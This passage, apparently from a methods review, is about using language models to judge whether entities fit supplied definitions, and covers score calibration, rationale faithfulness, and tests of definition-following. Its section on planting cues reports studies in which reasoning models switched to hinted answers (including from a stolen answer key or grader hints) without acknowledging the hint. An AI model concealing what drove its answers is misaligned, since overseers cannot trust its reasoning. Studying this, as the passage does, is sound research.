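Strict limits on the false positive rate matter when members of a concept are rare. Suppose a catalogue contains 100 planets and 10,000 other bodies. At a false positive rate of 15 per cent, a model would label 1,500 of the other bodies as planets. At 1 per cent, it would mislabel only 100. At that lower rate, a model that performed as Qwen2.5-32B did on safety would find 36 of the planets by answering directly and 24 by reasoning first.

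The cause seems to be that reasoning pushes the scores towards 0 and 1. Once the model has written a rationale concluding that the text is unsafe, its next word is almost settled, and the score mostly reflects that conclusion. In terms of the formula for voting, the score measures *p*(*V* | *x*, *R*) for one rationale, not *p*(*V* | *x*). Wrong verdicts then get scores as extreme as right ones, so no cut-off can separate them. In one example, the probability of "unsafe" for a harmless input rose from 9 per cent before the reasoning to 99 per cent after it.

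Chegini and colleagues also plot the average probability during the reasoning for inputs that ended as false positives, and it rises steadily. Part of that rise comes from choosing inputs whose final score was above 0.5. The distribution of scores over all the inputs is better evidence. The scores cluster at the two ends with reasoning and spread across the middle without it.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found the same narrowing when models scored the quality of answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for a single answer averaged 0.103 without a rationale and 0.039 with one. Leaving out the rationale also improved accuracy at picking the answer people preferred, by 6.6 points for the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.6 for GPT-4o. The models in both studies are well behind current ones,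 so the size of the effect may have changed. But the mechanism doesn't depend on a model being weak, because any model that follows its own argument will be nearly certain of the verdict once the argument is complete.

Reasoning can also help at strict cut-offs. On a set of questions about Covid-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6 per cent of the unsupported answers at the 1 per cent limit when it reasoned and 26.6 per cent when it didn't. It made very few false positives on that set, so there were few confident errors to reduce the share it could catch.

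To remedy this, Chegini and colleagues average the scores from the two conditions. On the Covid-19 questions, the average did better than either condition alone, at 79.2 per cent. For Qwen2.5-32B on safety, however, it did slightly worse than the direct score at every limit up to 5 per cent. Another option is to ask for strictness in the prompt. When QwQ-32B, with reasoning on, was instructed to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90 per cent certain, its sensitivity at the 1 per cent limit rose from 21.5 to 40.1 per cent on one set of user messages.

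If the provider does not return word probabilities, the user can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but this worked poorly at strict limits. Without reasoning, QwQ-32B's stated confidence gave a sensitivity of 10.0 per cent, compared with 30.6 per cent for its word probabilities. With reasoning, both were weak, at 15.5 per cent for stated confidence and 16.8 per cent for word probabilities.

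### Three faults in a rationale

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a rationale reflects what produced the verdict. A rationale can fail a reader in three ways:

- It can contain a false statement.
- It can argue for one verdict while the model gives the other.
- It can leave out something that influenced the verdict.

These faults need separate tests because a rationale can have one without another. For example, GPT-4's rationale for the brown dwarf was probably faithful in giving that phrase as a reason, even though the definition does not mention it.

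To find false statements, a reviewer splits the rationale into separate claims, then checks those about the entity against the description and those about the conditions for membership against the definition. GPT-4 misread a clause in Haslanger's definition of "woman", and checking the rationale against Klasnic's biography alone would not have caught the error.

Another model can do a first pass at comparing a rationale with a description. This is much like deciding whether an answer stays within its source, one of the tasks that Chegini and colleagues studied. A model trained for that task was right 83 per cent of the time when it reasoned first, but it flagged 17 per cent of the sound answers. It was instructed to count any information from outside the source as a fault. A checker with the same instructions would reject a rationale for using ordinary astronomy, so the instructions would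 have to allow such background knowledge.

To find contradictions, a reader can be asked to predict the verdict from the definition and the rationale. The reader sees neither the verdict nor any closing sentence that announces it, and answers "positive", "negative" or "cannot tell". Replacing the entity's name with a neutral label also helps, because the reader may otherwise judge the entity from memory. The share of predictions that match the verdicts measures how consistent the rationales and verdicts are. GPT-4's hedged rationale about the novelist, for instance, would have led a careful reader to predict "negative" instead of "positive".

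In a harder version, the reader has to predict what the model will do when the input changes. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses *simulatability* for how well an explanation supports such predictions, and distinguishes it from whether the explanation helps someone judge if an answer is correct. GPT-4 gave two grounds for rejecting the brown dwarf under the IAU's definition. A reader would therefore expect it to reject the same body if the words "brown dwarf" were removed from the description, because the body still wouldn't be orbiting the Sun. If the verdict changed to "positive", the rationale would have misled the reader about how the model decides.

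### Planting a cue

A reader can't tell from the rationale alone whether it omits something that influenced the verdict. The usual test is to add something to the prompt that should not affect the verdict, see whether the verdict changes, and then check whether the rationale mentions the addition.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach for chain-of-thought in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the position of the correct option. Models moved towards the biased answers and did not mention the features in their reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied a similar test to models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

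Young extended the test to twelve open-weight reasoning models. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint. For each question, Young then picked a wrong option at random and asked the question six more times, each time with a different hint pointing to that option. Young counted a hint as influencing the model only if the model changed its answer to the hinted option. This happened in 10,276 cases, and in each, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged its dependence on the hint.

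Overall, the reasoning did so in 69.7 per cent of the cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used had almost no relation to its rate. The kind of hint made a large difference:

| Hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% |
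| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from a stolen answer key | 79.4% |

(The remaining hint put the target option first in the list, and it changed too few answers to compare.)

These rates depend heavily on how acknowledgement is judged. A different procedure, which accepted any telltale phrase and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models, gave 82.6 per cent overall. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3 and 98.9 per cent. Young also measured 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double the earlier figure, and attributes the difference partly to blunter hints and a looser standard for acknowledgement. The rates are useful for comparing models within one study, but much less useful for comparisons across studies.

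Young may also attribute some changes in answers to the hint when they had other causes, because each model answered the plain question only once. If an answer changed to the target option for an unrelated reason, the reasoning had no influence to acknowledge, but the case still counts as a failure. Repeating the plain question, as Lukassen and colleagues do to measure the effect of wording, would show how often answers change to the target option without the hint.

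Young compares the reasoning a model produces before it answers with the answer the user sees. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5 per cent of the time and the visible answer 28.6 per cent. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Young takes this gap as a sign that the models suppress mention of the hint. The answer format may be a simpler explanation for much of it, since the prompt asked for exactly one option and an answer that is mostly a letter has little room to mention anything else. Even so, a user who keeps only the visible answer discards the text most likely to reveal what influenced it.

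In the planet case, a cue could be a sentence in the description saying that a public database lists the body as a planet. This resembles the data tag in Young's test. When that tag changed an answer, the model failed to acknowledge it in its reasoning about three times in ten. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models often used a bare answer without mentioning it but were more likely to mention a hint given as an equation they had to work through. A statement that names the class is a bare answer, so if one gets into a description by accident, as may have happened in Allen and Groth's tests on CaLiGraph, the rationales may well not mention it.

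*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a rationale can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. Suppose the planted sentence leads the model to look harder for evidence of a solar orbit, and it finds some in the description and decides on that basis. The rationale is incomplete because it doesn't say what prompted the search, but it does give the evidence that settled the verdict. This may be enough for a reviewer who wants to know whether the verdict follows from the definition, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model would have reached the same verdict without the planted sentence.

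### Editing the rationale

A researcher can also alter the rationale and see whether the verdict changes. According to Young's survey, Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes and paraphrasing it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

Allen's two calls let a user leave the rationale slot empty, insert a rationale for the opposite verdict, or reverse one premise, for example by writing that the brown dwarf does orbit the Sun. If the verdict never changes, the rationale has no effect, and the verdict comes from the definition and the description.

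A verdict that does change is harder to interpret, because the model may only be following the second prompt's instruction to use the rationale's argument. The edit tests the step from rationale to verdict. It does not show what led the model to write the original rationale, which is the step a misleading cue in the description would affect. To test both steps, a user needs to plant misleading cues in descriptions as well as edit rationales.

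*Thought Branches* (2025) combines the two ideas. It starts from a prompt with a hint, cuts the model's reasoning at different points and has the model continue from each point many times. If the share of continuations that give the hinted answer jumps after one sentence, the hint influenced the answer at that sentence, whereas a gradual rise over the whole text means that the hint slightly biased many steps.

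A more direct approach would be to examine the model's internal states. In *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026) swapped these states between inputs in two small models. The swaps could change the class that a model assigned to an entity, but they also disturbed the model's other information about the entity.

### What a reviewer can do with a rationale

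A reviewer can check a rationale as an argument even if it doesn't report what produced the verdict. For example, the brown dwarf's distance from the Sun is a good reason to answer "negative" under the IAU's definition, however GPT-4 reached that answer. With only a verdict, the reviewer would have to judge the whole case from the beginning.

This benefit depends on the reviewer checking the rationale. In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the response also gave sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions in a rationale are therefore useful to a reviewer, and a prompt that removes them may make errors harder to notice.

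Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied high-school graduates who could follow an argument but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Participants saw eight difficult questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an AI answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Each condition had 25 participants.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
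|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only arguments for and against help, but their figures support this less well than the abstract suggests. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more correct answers and no more wrong ones than people who saw no explanation, and their overall accuracy, 60.4 per cent, was the same as with arguments for and against. Each figure rests on only about a hundred judgements, so a difference of seven points between two conditions could easily be chance. People who saw a one-sided argument accepted wrong answers at the highest rate, which is a reason for some caution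 about Allen's first prompt, since it is a request for such an argument.

In another experiment, explanations helped people catch errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. When they saw only the AI's prediction, they recovered from wrong predictions 27.5 per cent of the time. Adding an explanation written by a language model raised this to 47.5 per cent, and raised their agreement with correct predictions from 62.5 to 89.2 per cent.

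The tasks may explain the difference. An LSAT question usually contains everything needed to test an argument about it, whereas a wrong step in a physics solution can look fine to someone who doesn't know the physics. Judging whether something falls under a concept can resemble either task. A reviewer who has the IAU's definition of a planet and a good description of the body can check most of a rationale. But it takes an astronomer to judge whether the body has cleared its orbit, and a fluent rationale could persuade a layperson on that point even if it were wrong.

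The danger is greater when the reviewers' answers will serve as the reference labels. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people who saw a model's explanations while labelling data agreed more with the model's labels, and therefore with one another. Both kinds of agreement are normally signs of good labels, but here the explanations had raised them. People who label a reference set should give their own answers before they see any rationale.

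## Checking that the model applies the definition it was given

A rationale can cite every clause of a definition even if the verdict came from what the model learned about the concept in training. To find out whether the verdict depends on the definition, a researcher has to change the definition and see whether the verdict changes. Allen's results from October 2023 allow a first check, because GPT-4 judged the same entities under three definitions of each concept.

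### Allen's six definitions

For "planet", Allen used the IAU's final definition, its earlier draft and the entry in the *Oxford English Dictionary* (OED), which covers bodies that orbit the Sun, similar bodies around other stars, and moons. For "woman", Allen used the definitions from the OED ("an adult female human being"), Haslanger and the Homosaurus.

For each concept, Allen drew fifty members and fifty non-members from Wikidata. The non-planets belonged to the wider class "substellar object", and the non-women were men, non-binary people and trans men. The table gives the results with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

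| Concept | Definition | Agreed with Wikidata (of 100) | Kappa | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| planet | IAU, final | 98 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| planet | IAU, draft | 97 | 0.94 | 1 | 2 |
| planet | OED | 96 | 0.92 | 1 | 3 |
| woman | Homosaurus | 98 | 0.96 | 0 | 2 |
| woman | Haslanger | 97 | 0.94 | 2 | 1 |
| woman | OED | 96 | 0.92 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-4 is several generations old, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The 18 disagreements involve only ten entities, because some recur under two or three definitions. Allen attributed twelve of the disagreements to Wikidata and six to GPT-4. He found four of the 18 rationales faulty: three did not support the verdict, and three contained a false statement or faulty reasoning, with two having both faults. Allen did this review alone, which the paper lists as a limitation, and the count of faulty rationales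 excludes the 582 verdicts that agreed with Wikidata.

The agreements matter more here, because at least 41 of the bodies GPT-4 accepted under the final IAU text don't meet its requirement to orbit the Sun. The draft requires only an orbit around "a star", so the two texts, applied as written, should give different verdicts on every planet of another star, and therefore on most of the fifty members. GPT-4's verdicts differed on only one of the hundred bodies, 1998 SN165, which orbits the Sun beyond Neptune.

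The definitions did have some effect, though the difference was only two bodies. GPT-4 accepted three bodies beyond Neptune under the OED's definition, two of them under the draft and only one under the final text. One would expect this order, since the draft adds the roundness condition and the final text adds the condition about clearing the orbit.

GPT-4 appealed to the word "Sun" when it rejected the brown dwarf, and Allen describes this as a literal reading of a "problematic" term. But GPT-4 also had another reason to reject that body, and it accepted dozens of others despite the same clause.

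GPT-4's verdicts under Haslanger's definition raise the same doubt. It accepted 48 of the 50 women, although short biographies seldom mention subordination. In one of its two rejections, it reversed the clause about subordinate positions, concluding that Waltraud Klasnic probably met it because she had been a governor.

A model that applied the ordinary meanings of "planet" and "woman" instead of the six definitions would have scored about the same, because Wikidata's labels largely follow ordinary usage.

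### When a loose reading is acceptable

GPT-4 arguably read the IAU's text sensibly. A person who writes "the Sun" in a definition of "planet" may mean "its star", and a good assistant interprets clumsy instructions by their purpose. This defence is fair when the purpose is clear, the clause looks like a slip and the user wants a usable list. For example, an astronomer tidying a catalogue of planets around other stars couldn't use a classifier that rejected them all because the definition said "the Sun".

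A charitable reading is hard to defend when the user is testing the definition's wording. A conceptual engineer who has drafted "orbits the Sun" needs to see that it excludes planets of other stars, and a model that reads it charitably hides the fault. A clause that looks like a mistake may also be deliberate. The IAU's resolution was about bodies in the Solar System, so "the Sun" was intended, and the best answer about a planet of another star may be that the definition doesn't cover such cases. Haslanger's clauses on subordination are the point of the definition, and a model that skips them is applying the concept Haslanger wanted to replace. A loose reading is also risky when an organisation has published a rule and has to apply it in the same way to everyone.

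Even when the user welcomes a charitable reading, the model should state that reading and apply it consistently. Here, it should say in its rationale that it takes "the Sun" to mean "its star", and read the clause that way for the brown dwarf as well. The user can also test for this by changing the clause to "in orbit around the Sun and not around any other star", which rules out the charitable reading. If the model still accepts planets of other stars, it isn't applying the clause.

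### Taking the definition away

The simplest test is to have the model judge the same entities again, given only the concept's name. Peskine, Korenčić and colleagues did this in *Definitions Matter*, asking GPT-3.5 whether each of 823 tweets mentioned each of nine conspiracy theories about Covid-19. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing.

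The model scored 0.398 when it was given only a theory's name, such as "Satanism" or "Harmful Radiation". It scored 0.442 with definitions it had written itself from 25 tweets about each theory and 25 others, and 0.516 with the definitions from the human annotators' guidelines. The annotators' definitions raised precision from 33 to 46 per cent and lowered sensitivity only from 85 to 82 per cent, so they mainly stopped the model from applying the names too widely.

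Peskine and colleagues also checked whether the content of a definition mattered. Of the 45 definitions the model had written, those closer in meaning to the human ones tended to work better, with a rank correlation of 0.375. The correlation between a definition's length and how well it worked was only 0.062. This is moderate evidence that the model used what the definitions said. A smaller language model trained on labelled tweets still scored far higher, at 0.780.

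More recent models have narrowed that gap on an easier task, deciding whether a post is conspiratorial at all. In *From Past Outbreaks to Future Threats*, Schlicht, Korenčić and colleagues (2026) gave models a definition of "conspiracy theory" and posts about four epidemics. Without labelled examples, the models matched or beat smaller models trained on such posts. But a good score with a definition in the prompt doesn't measure how much the definition contributed.

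Giving a model a definition sometimes doesn't help. In *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked seven models to name the fallacy in arguments from seven datasets, with and without definitions of the fallacies. The prompt without definitions gave the better result for 24 of the 49 pairs of model and dataset. Names like "ad hominem" appear in many textbooks, so the models had probably already learned what they mean.

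If removing the definition doesn't change the score, the model may not be using the definition, or the definition may match how the model already uses the word. This test is most informative when the definition differs from ordinary usage, as Haslanger's does.

### Changing the names

Political scientists face this problem whenever they use a *codebook*, the written rules that tell people how to label texts. Two codebooks can define the same word differently. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) points out that the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, whereas another coding scheme, CAMEO, does not count them as protests. A model that labels "protests" using its own definition measures neither concept.

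Halterman and Keith tested small open models on three codebooks, covering American protests, political violence in Pakistan and party manifestos. They found signs that one model, Mistral-7B, wasn't applying the codebooks' rules. The manifesto codebook's category for support of the welfare state has the note "This category excludes education", but the model put a sentence about education funding there. It also labelled a news story a "rally", a word that appeared in the first sentence, although the story fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. In another test, they cut the Pakistan codebook down to category names and one-sentence definitions, and the model's score rose when they removed the definitions too.

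One of their tests replaces each name with a meaningless placeholder such as LABEL_1, so that the model has to rely on the definition. Both models they tested did worse. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With short definitions, the models were right 61 per cent of the time under the real names and had a weighted F1 (the average of the categories' F1 scores, weighted by category size) of 0.57 under the placeholders. With labelled examples but no definitions, the figures were 45 per cent and 0.15. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, but the contrast is large enough to show that much of the models' performance under the placeholders came from the definitions.

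The result is somewhat uncertain because a few of the original names remained elsewhere in the prompts. A definition can also reveal which concept it defines, even without the name. For example, a model will still identify "planet" if the prompt calls the concept "K" but includes the IAU's text about hydrostatic equilibrium and clearing the neighbourhood.

A harsher test keeps the familiar names but swaps their definitions. Suppose the codebook gives the definition of a riot under the label "assassination". For a report of a riot, a model that follows the codebook should answer "assassination", while one that relies on the label's name will answer "riot". Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran this test on the same three codebooks. The table shows what share of answers fitted the swapped definitions and what share fitted the original ones.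 The remaining answers fitted neither.

| Codebook | Model | Followed the swapped definition | Kept the original meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| American protests | Mistral-7B | 10.8% | 55.8% |
| American protests | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5% | 57.0% |
| Violence in Pakistan | Mistral-7B | 12.9% | 20.9% |
| Violence in Pakistan | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5% | 45.0% |
| Party manifestos | Mistral-7B | 3.2% | 30.3% |
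| Party manifestos | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 49.5% |

(The figures for Mistral-7B average ten rearrangements over 1,000 texts. Those for Llama-3.3-70B come from one rearrangement and 200 texts.)

Low scores on swapped definitions show that the names strongly influenced these models' verdicts, but they don't prove that a model would ignore an ordinary revision of a definition, such as a new exclusion. These models are old, and the test is unnatural, since a human coder who found a riot described under "assassination" would suspect a misprint.

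Training on labelled texts reinforced the labels' original meanings and did little to help the models follow new definitions. Mishra and colleagues trained two small models on each of the three datasets, and accuracy under the original codebook improved in all six cases. Under the swapped codebooks, the share of answers that kept the original meaning rose by between 5 and 29 percentage points. The share that followed the definitions rose reliably in only one case, by 2 points.

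Labelled examples in the prompt can also lead the model away from the definition it was given. When Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of "assassination" and "terrorism" but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral-7B had a weighted F1 of 0.37 against the new definitions. Relabelling the examples to match raised it to 0.74. Someone who revises a definition should therefore check that the example labels still fit it.

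Swap tests, which pair label names with the wrong definitions, are easy to misread. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) had models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tried every way of matching the three label names to the three definitions. GPT-4's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.83 with the correct matching and averaged 0.74 over the five incorrect ones. They interpret such drops as a sign that models generally prioritize the supplied definitions.

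The meaning of GPT-4's score of 0.74 depends on which answers count as correct. The paper's account suggests that the original labels do. In that case, a model that followed every swapped definition would average about −0.2, because with three equally common labels, each of the three ways to exchange two definitions gives an MCC of 0, and each of the two ways to rotate all three gives −0.5. A score of 0.74 would then mean that GPT-4 almost always kept to the original meanings.

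### Changing one clause

Real revisions to a definition usually change a clause, so a test that does the same is closer to what most users need. Mohammadi and colleagues included a mild version of this test. For instance, they changed "entailment" to mean that the second sentence is *possibly* true given the first, instead of necessarily true. Taken literally, this moves many "neutral" pairs into "entailment", but GPT-4's score stayed at 0.83. GPT-4 declined to answer when the definitions were flatly wrong, so it had evidently processed them, but it missed the small change.

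Halterman and Keith tested models with a clause that none could have learned in training. They added a note to a category saying that it does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about supporting elephants to the document. The test covers all four combinations of including or omitting the note and the sentence. The model should withhold the label only when both are present. A model must get all four combinations right to pass, so the test catches models that fail to apply the note as well as models whose verdict changes at any mention of an elephant. The two small models they tested did poorly.

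Current models do much better with clauses. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 on published definitions of six contested concepts. The models could answer "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate". In one case, about a dozen people had protested outside a high school. All three models included the event under a definition that requires three participants and excluded it under one that requires fifty. In another, militants had stabbed a government minister, who survived. All three models counted this as an assassination under a definition that covers failed attempts and excluded it under the same definition restricted to successful ones. Each time they excluded an event, the models cited the clause that differed. Mamaev and colleagues chose these cases as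 illustrations, so they show that the models can apply such clauses but not how often they do.

In 2024 the Crowd Counting Consortium stopped counting labour strikes and the pickets of striking workers as protests. Gemma, Qwen and Sonnet each judged 3,249 texts under the old and new editions of the definition. Under the new edition, 264 of Gemma's verdicts changed from "include" to "exclude" and only 10 changed the other way. The figures were 284 and 8 for Qwen, and 309 and 14 for Sonnet. If the models had ignored the new exclusion, we would not expect their verdicts to change so consistently in one direction.

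The two definitions of assassination allow a check that needs no labels. Adding a condition can only remove members, so everything included under the stricter definition should also be included under the looser one. Depending on the model, this held for 90.4 to 95.5 per cent of the texts. For the rest, the model's two verdicts contradict each other, whatever the correct label is. Allen's data could be checked in the same way, since anything that meets the final IAU definition must be nearly round and orbit a star, as the draft requires.

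### Definition against wording

Verdicts can also change because the new definition is worded differently, or at random. Mamaev and colleagues therefore compared two rates. *Definition sensitivity* is the share of texts that get a different verdict when one definition replaces a competing one, averaged over pairs of definitions. The *paraphrase floor* is the share that get a different verdict when a definition is reworded but keeps its meaning. Lukassen and colleagues compared changed prompts with repeated ones for the same reason. The table shows both rates as percentages, with definition sensitivity first.

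| Concept | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 / 5.6 | 44.1 / 8.7 | 47.1 / 12.0 |
| Assassination | 53.7 / 11.7 | 40.3 / 15.2 | 48.6 / 12.1 |
| Terrorism | 41.1 / 13.8 | 22.1 / 10.9 | 38.8 / 13.9 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 / 7.6 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 21.0 / 11.8 |
| Fake news | 17.2 / 9.7 | 14.3 / 4.9 | 61.0 / 22.2 |
| Hate speech | 3.4 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |

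Changing the definition always changed 1.8 to 7 times as many verdicts as rewording it. This is good evidence that current models use the definitions they receive. For comparison, replacing the IAU's draft with the final text changed 1 per cent of GPT-4's verdicts.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the sample. For protest and assassination, the researchers deliberately included borderline texts, on which definitions tend to differ. The hate speech texts were a random sample, and no model labelled more than 3.3 per cent of them as hate speech under any definition. With so few candidates, even a model that applied every definition perfectly would change few verdicts. Low sensitivity therefore suggests that a model is not applying the definition only if the sample contains entities that the definitions treat differently.

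Sonnet's figures for fake news are mostly an artefact of batching. It received the texts in batches of up to fifty and tended to give a whole batch the same label, so a switch from "exclude" to "indeterminate" could change fifty verdicts at once. Its floor for assassination may also have little to do with wording, because repeating the same prompt on a small subset changed 12.2 per cent of its verdicts. Sensitivity also doesn't measure correctness, since a model could respond to every change of definition and still misapply every definition. Mamaev and colleagues had no correct labels to compare the verdicts with.

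Other recent tests give a word a definition that conflicts with its usual meaning. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) used prompts stating, for example, that "letter" means "mouse". Across 870 pairs of words, the probability of the redefined word in a fitting sentence rose from 0 to 59 per cent, and that of the usual word fell from 18 to 2 per cent. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) used 1,244 questions that give a word a new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning in 99.8 per cent of them, GPT-5.6-terra in 95.0 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 63.0 per cent.

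The strongest current models can thus ignore a word's usual meaning when the prompt explicitly replaces it. "The Sun" in the IAU's text is a harder case, because nothing in the prompt indicates that the definition is narrower than ordinary usage. Models also differ enough that a user should test the one they plan to use.

### A test with ten bodies

The IAU's draft and final definitions of "planet" are enough for a small test. Both require a nearly round shape. The draft also requires that the body orbit a star and be neither a star nor a satellite of a planet. The final definition instead requires that it orbit the Sun and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

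Ten bodies meet the draft and fail the final text:

- Ceres, Pluto, Haumea, Makemake and Eris, which the IAU recognises as dwarf planets. They orbit the Sun but haven't cleared their orbits.
- 51 Pegasi b, HD 209458 b, Proxima Centauri b, TRAPPIST-1 e and Kepler-186 f, which orbit other stars.

The user writes a short description of each body, giving its shape, what it orbits and whether it shares its orbit with many other bodies. The descriptions should omit the words "planet", "dwarf planet" and "exoplanet" and use a code in place of each name, because a model could otherwise rely on what it learned in training about Pluto's reclassification. Pluto's description could read: "Body 2 is nearly round, orbits the Sun every 248 years and shares its region with many other icy bodies." The model then judges all ten bodies under each of the two definitions, in separate prompts, for twenty verdicts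 in total.

Since 2006, people have ordinarily used the word "planet" for the planets of other stars but not for the dwarf planets. Only ten of the twenty verdicts can therefore show whether the model is applying the supplied definition or its own notion of a planet. These are the verdicts on the dwarf planets under the draft and on the planets of other stars under the final text. The table shows how many positive verdicts to expect from four kinds of model.

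| What the model does | Dwarf planets, draft | Dwarf planets, final text | Planets of other stars, draft | Planets of other stars, final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies both definitions as written | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Uses the ordinary notion of a planet | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Reads "the Sun" as "its star" | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Accepts anything planet-like | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An ordinary reference set would hardly distinguish a model that applies the definition it was given from one that uses only the ordinary notion of a planet. Suppose these ten bodies were part of a set of a hundred, and both definitions agreed with ordinary usage on the other ninety. A model that used only the ordinary notion would misjudge the five dwarf planets under the draft and the five planets of other stars under the final text, so it would score 95 per cent under each definition.

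Real results will be less tidy than the table. To allow for chance, the user should run every prompt at least twice and add a paraphrase of each definition. A verdict that changes between identical runs is little evidence of the definition's effect. If the model splits a group, for example by accepting three dwarf planets and rejecting two, that is a reason to read the rationales and check whether the descriptions of the rejected bodies omit a relevant fact or hint at the ordinary answer.

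A perfect result on so few bodies rules out only gross failures. If its errors were independent, a model that followed the definition 74 per cent of the time would still get all ten informative verdicts right about once in twenty tries (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show that the rate is above 95 per cent, a user would need about sixty informative verdicts without an error.

If the model accepts the planets of other stars under the final text, the user can add "and not around any other star" and run those five again. If the model now rejects them, it was probably reading the clause loosely, whereas if it still accepts them, it was probably not using the clause. If the model rejects the dwarf planets under the draft, it may help to add a sentence warning that the definition differs from current usage. The user should then try the new wording on different bodies, because it was fitted to these ten. The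 new bodies can be invented, since the model needs only a description.

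## Leanings toward yes or no, and asking for both sides

A model that has to answer "positive" or "negative" may have grounds for one answer, both, or neither. The brown dwarf's distance from the Sun supports only "negative" under the IAU's definition. A planet of another star gives grounds for both answers, because it meets that definition if "the Sun" means "its star" and fails it if the words mean our own Sun. Waltraud Klasnic's biography gives grounds for neither, because it omits the facts that Haslanger's definition of "woman" requires.

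A one-word verdict looks the same in all three situations. When the grounds don't settle the answer, the verdict depends on other things, such as a habit of preferring one answer, the order of the options or chance. Allen's template makes "negative" the default when information is missing, but it has no rule for conflicting grounds.

### Which way models lean

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a tendency called acquiescence bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether language models do the same. Five models answered binary questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid. The neutral version of each question offered two options, for example "Valid" and "Void". Other versions proposed the first option and asked for a yes or no, either directly ("Is this clause valid?") or by asking whether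 the model agreed or disagreed that the clause was valid.

The table shows how often each model rejected the first option, as a share of its 3,394 answers in English.

| Model | Neutral choice | "Is this valid?" | "Do you disagree that this is valid?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 41% | 59% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 20% | 62% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12% | 29% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 63% | 92% |
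| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 57% |

The English figures in Braun fit a leaning toward rejection better than a leaning toward the word "no". Braun concludes that the models favour "no" even when it means agreement, because four of the five said "no" to the "disagree" question more often than they had rejected the first option in the neutral version. But "no" to that question means accepting the first option, so the right comparison is with how often they had accepted it. All five models said "no" less often than that. GPT-4o, for example, accepted the option 2,129 times in the neutral version and said "no" to the "disagree" question 1,476 times. The order of the options may explain part of the difference, since the neutral version always listed the same option first. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

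Models also tend to say "no" when they don't know the answer. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, sorted questions from seven datasets by whether each of four models knew the answer, was wrong about it or did not know. They then put each question in two forms, one calling for "yes" or "no" and the other for a choice between two options that spelled out the answers. For each form, let Δ be the model's accuracy on items whose correct answer is "no" minus its accuracy on items whose correct answer is "yes". Their bias score is

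½ × (Δ for the yes/no form − Δ for the choice form)

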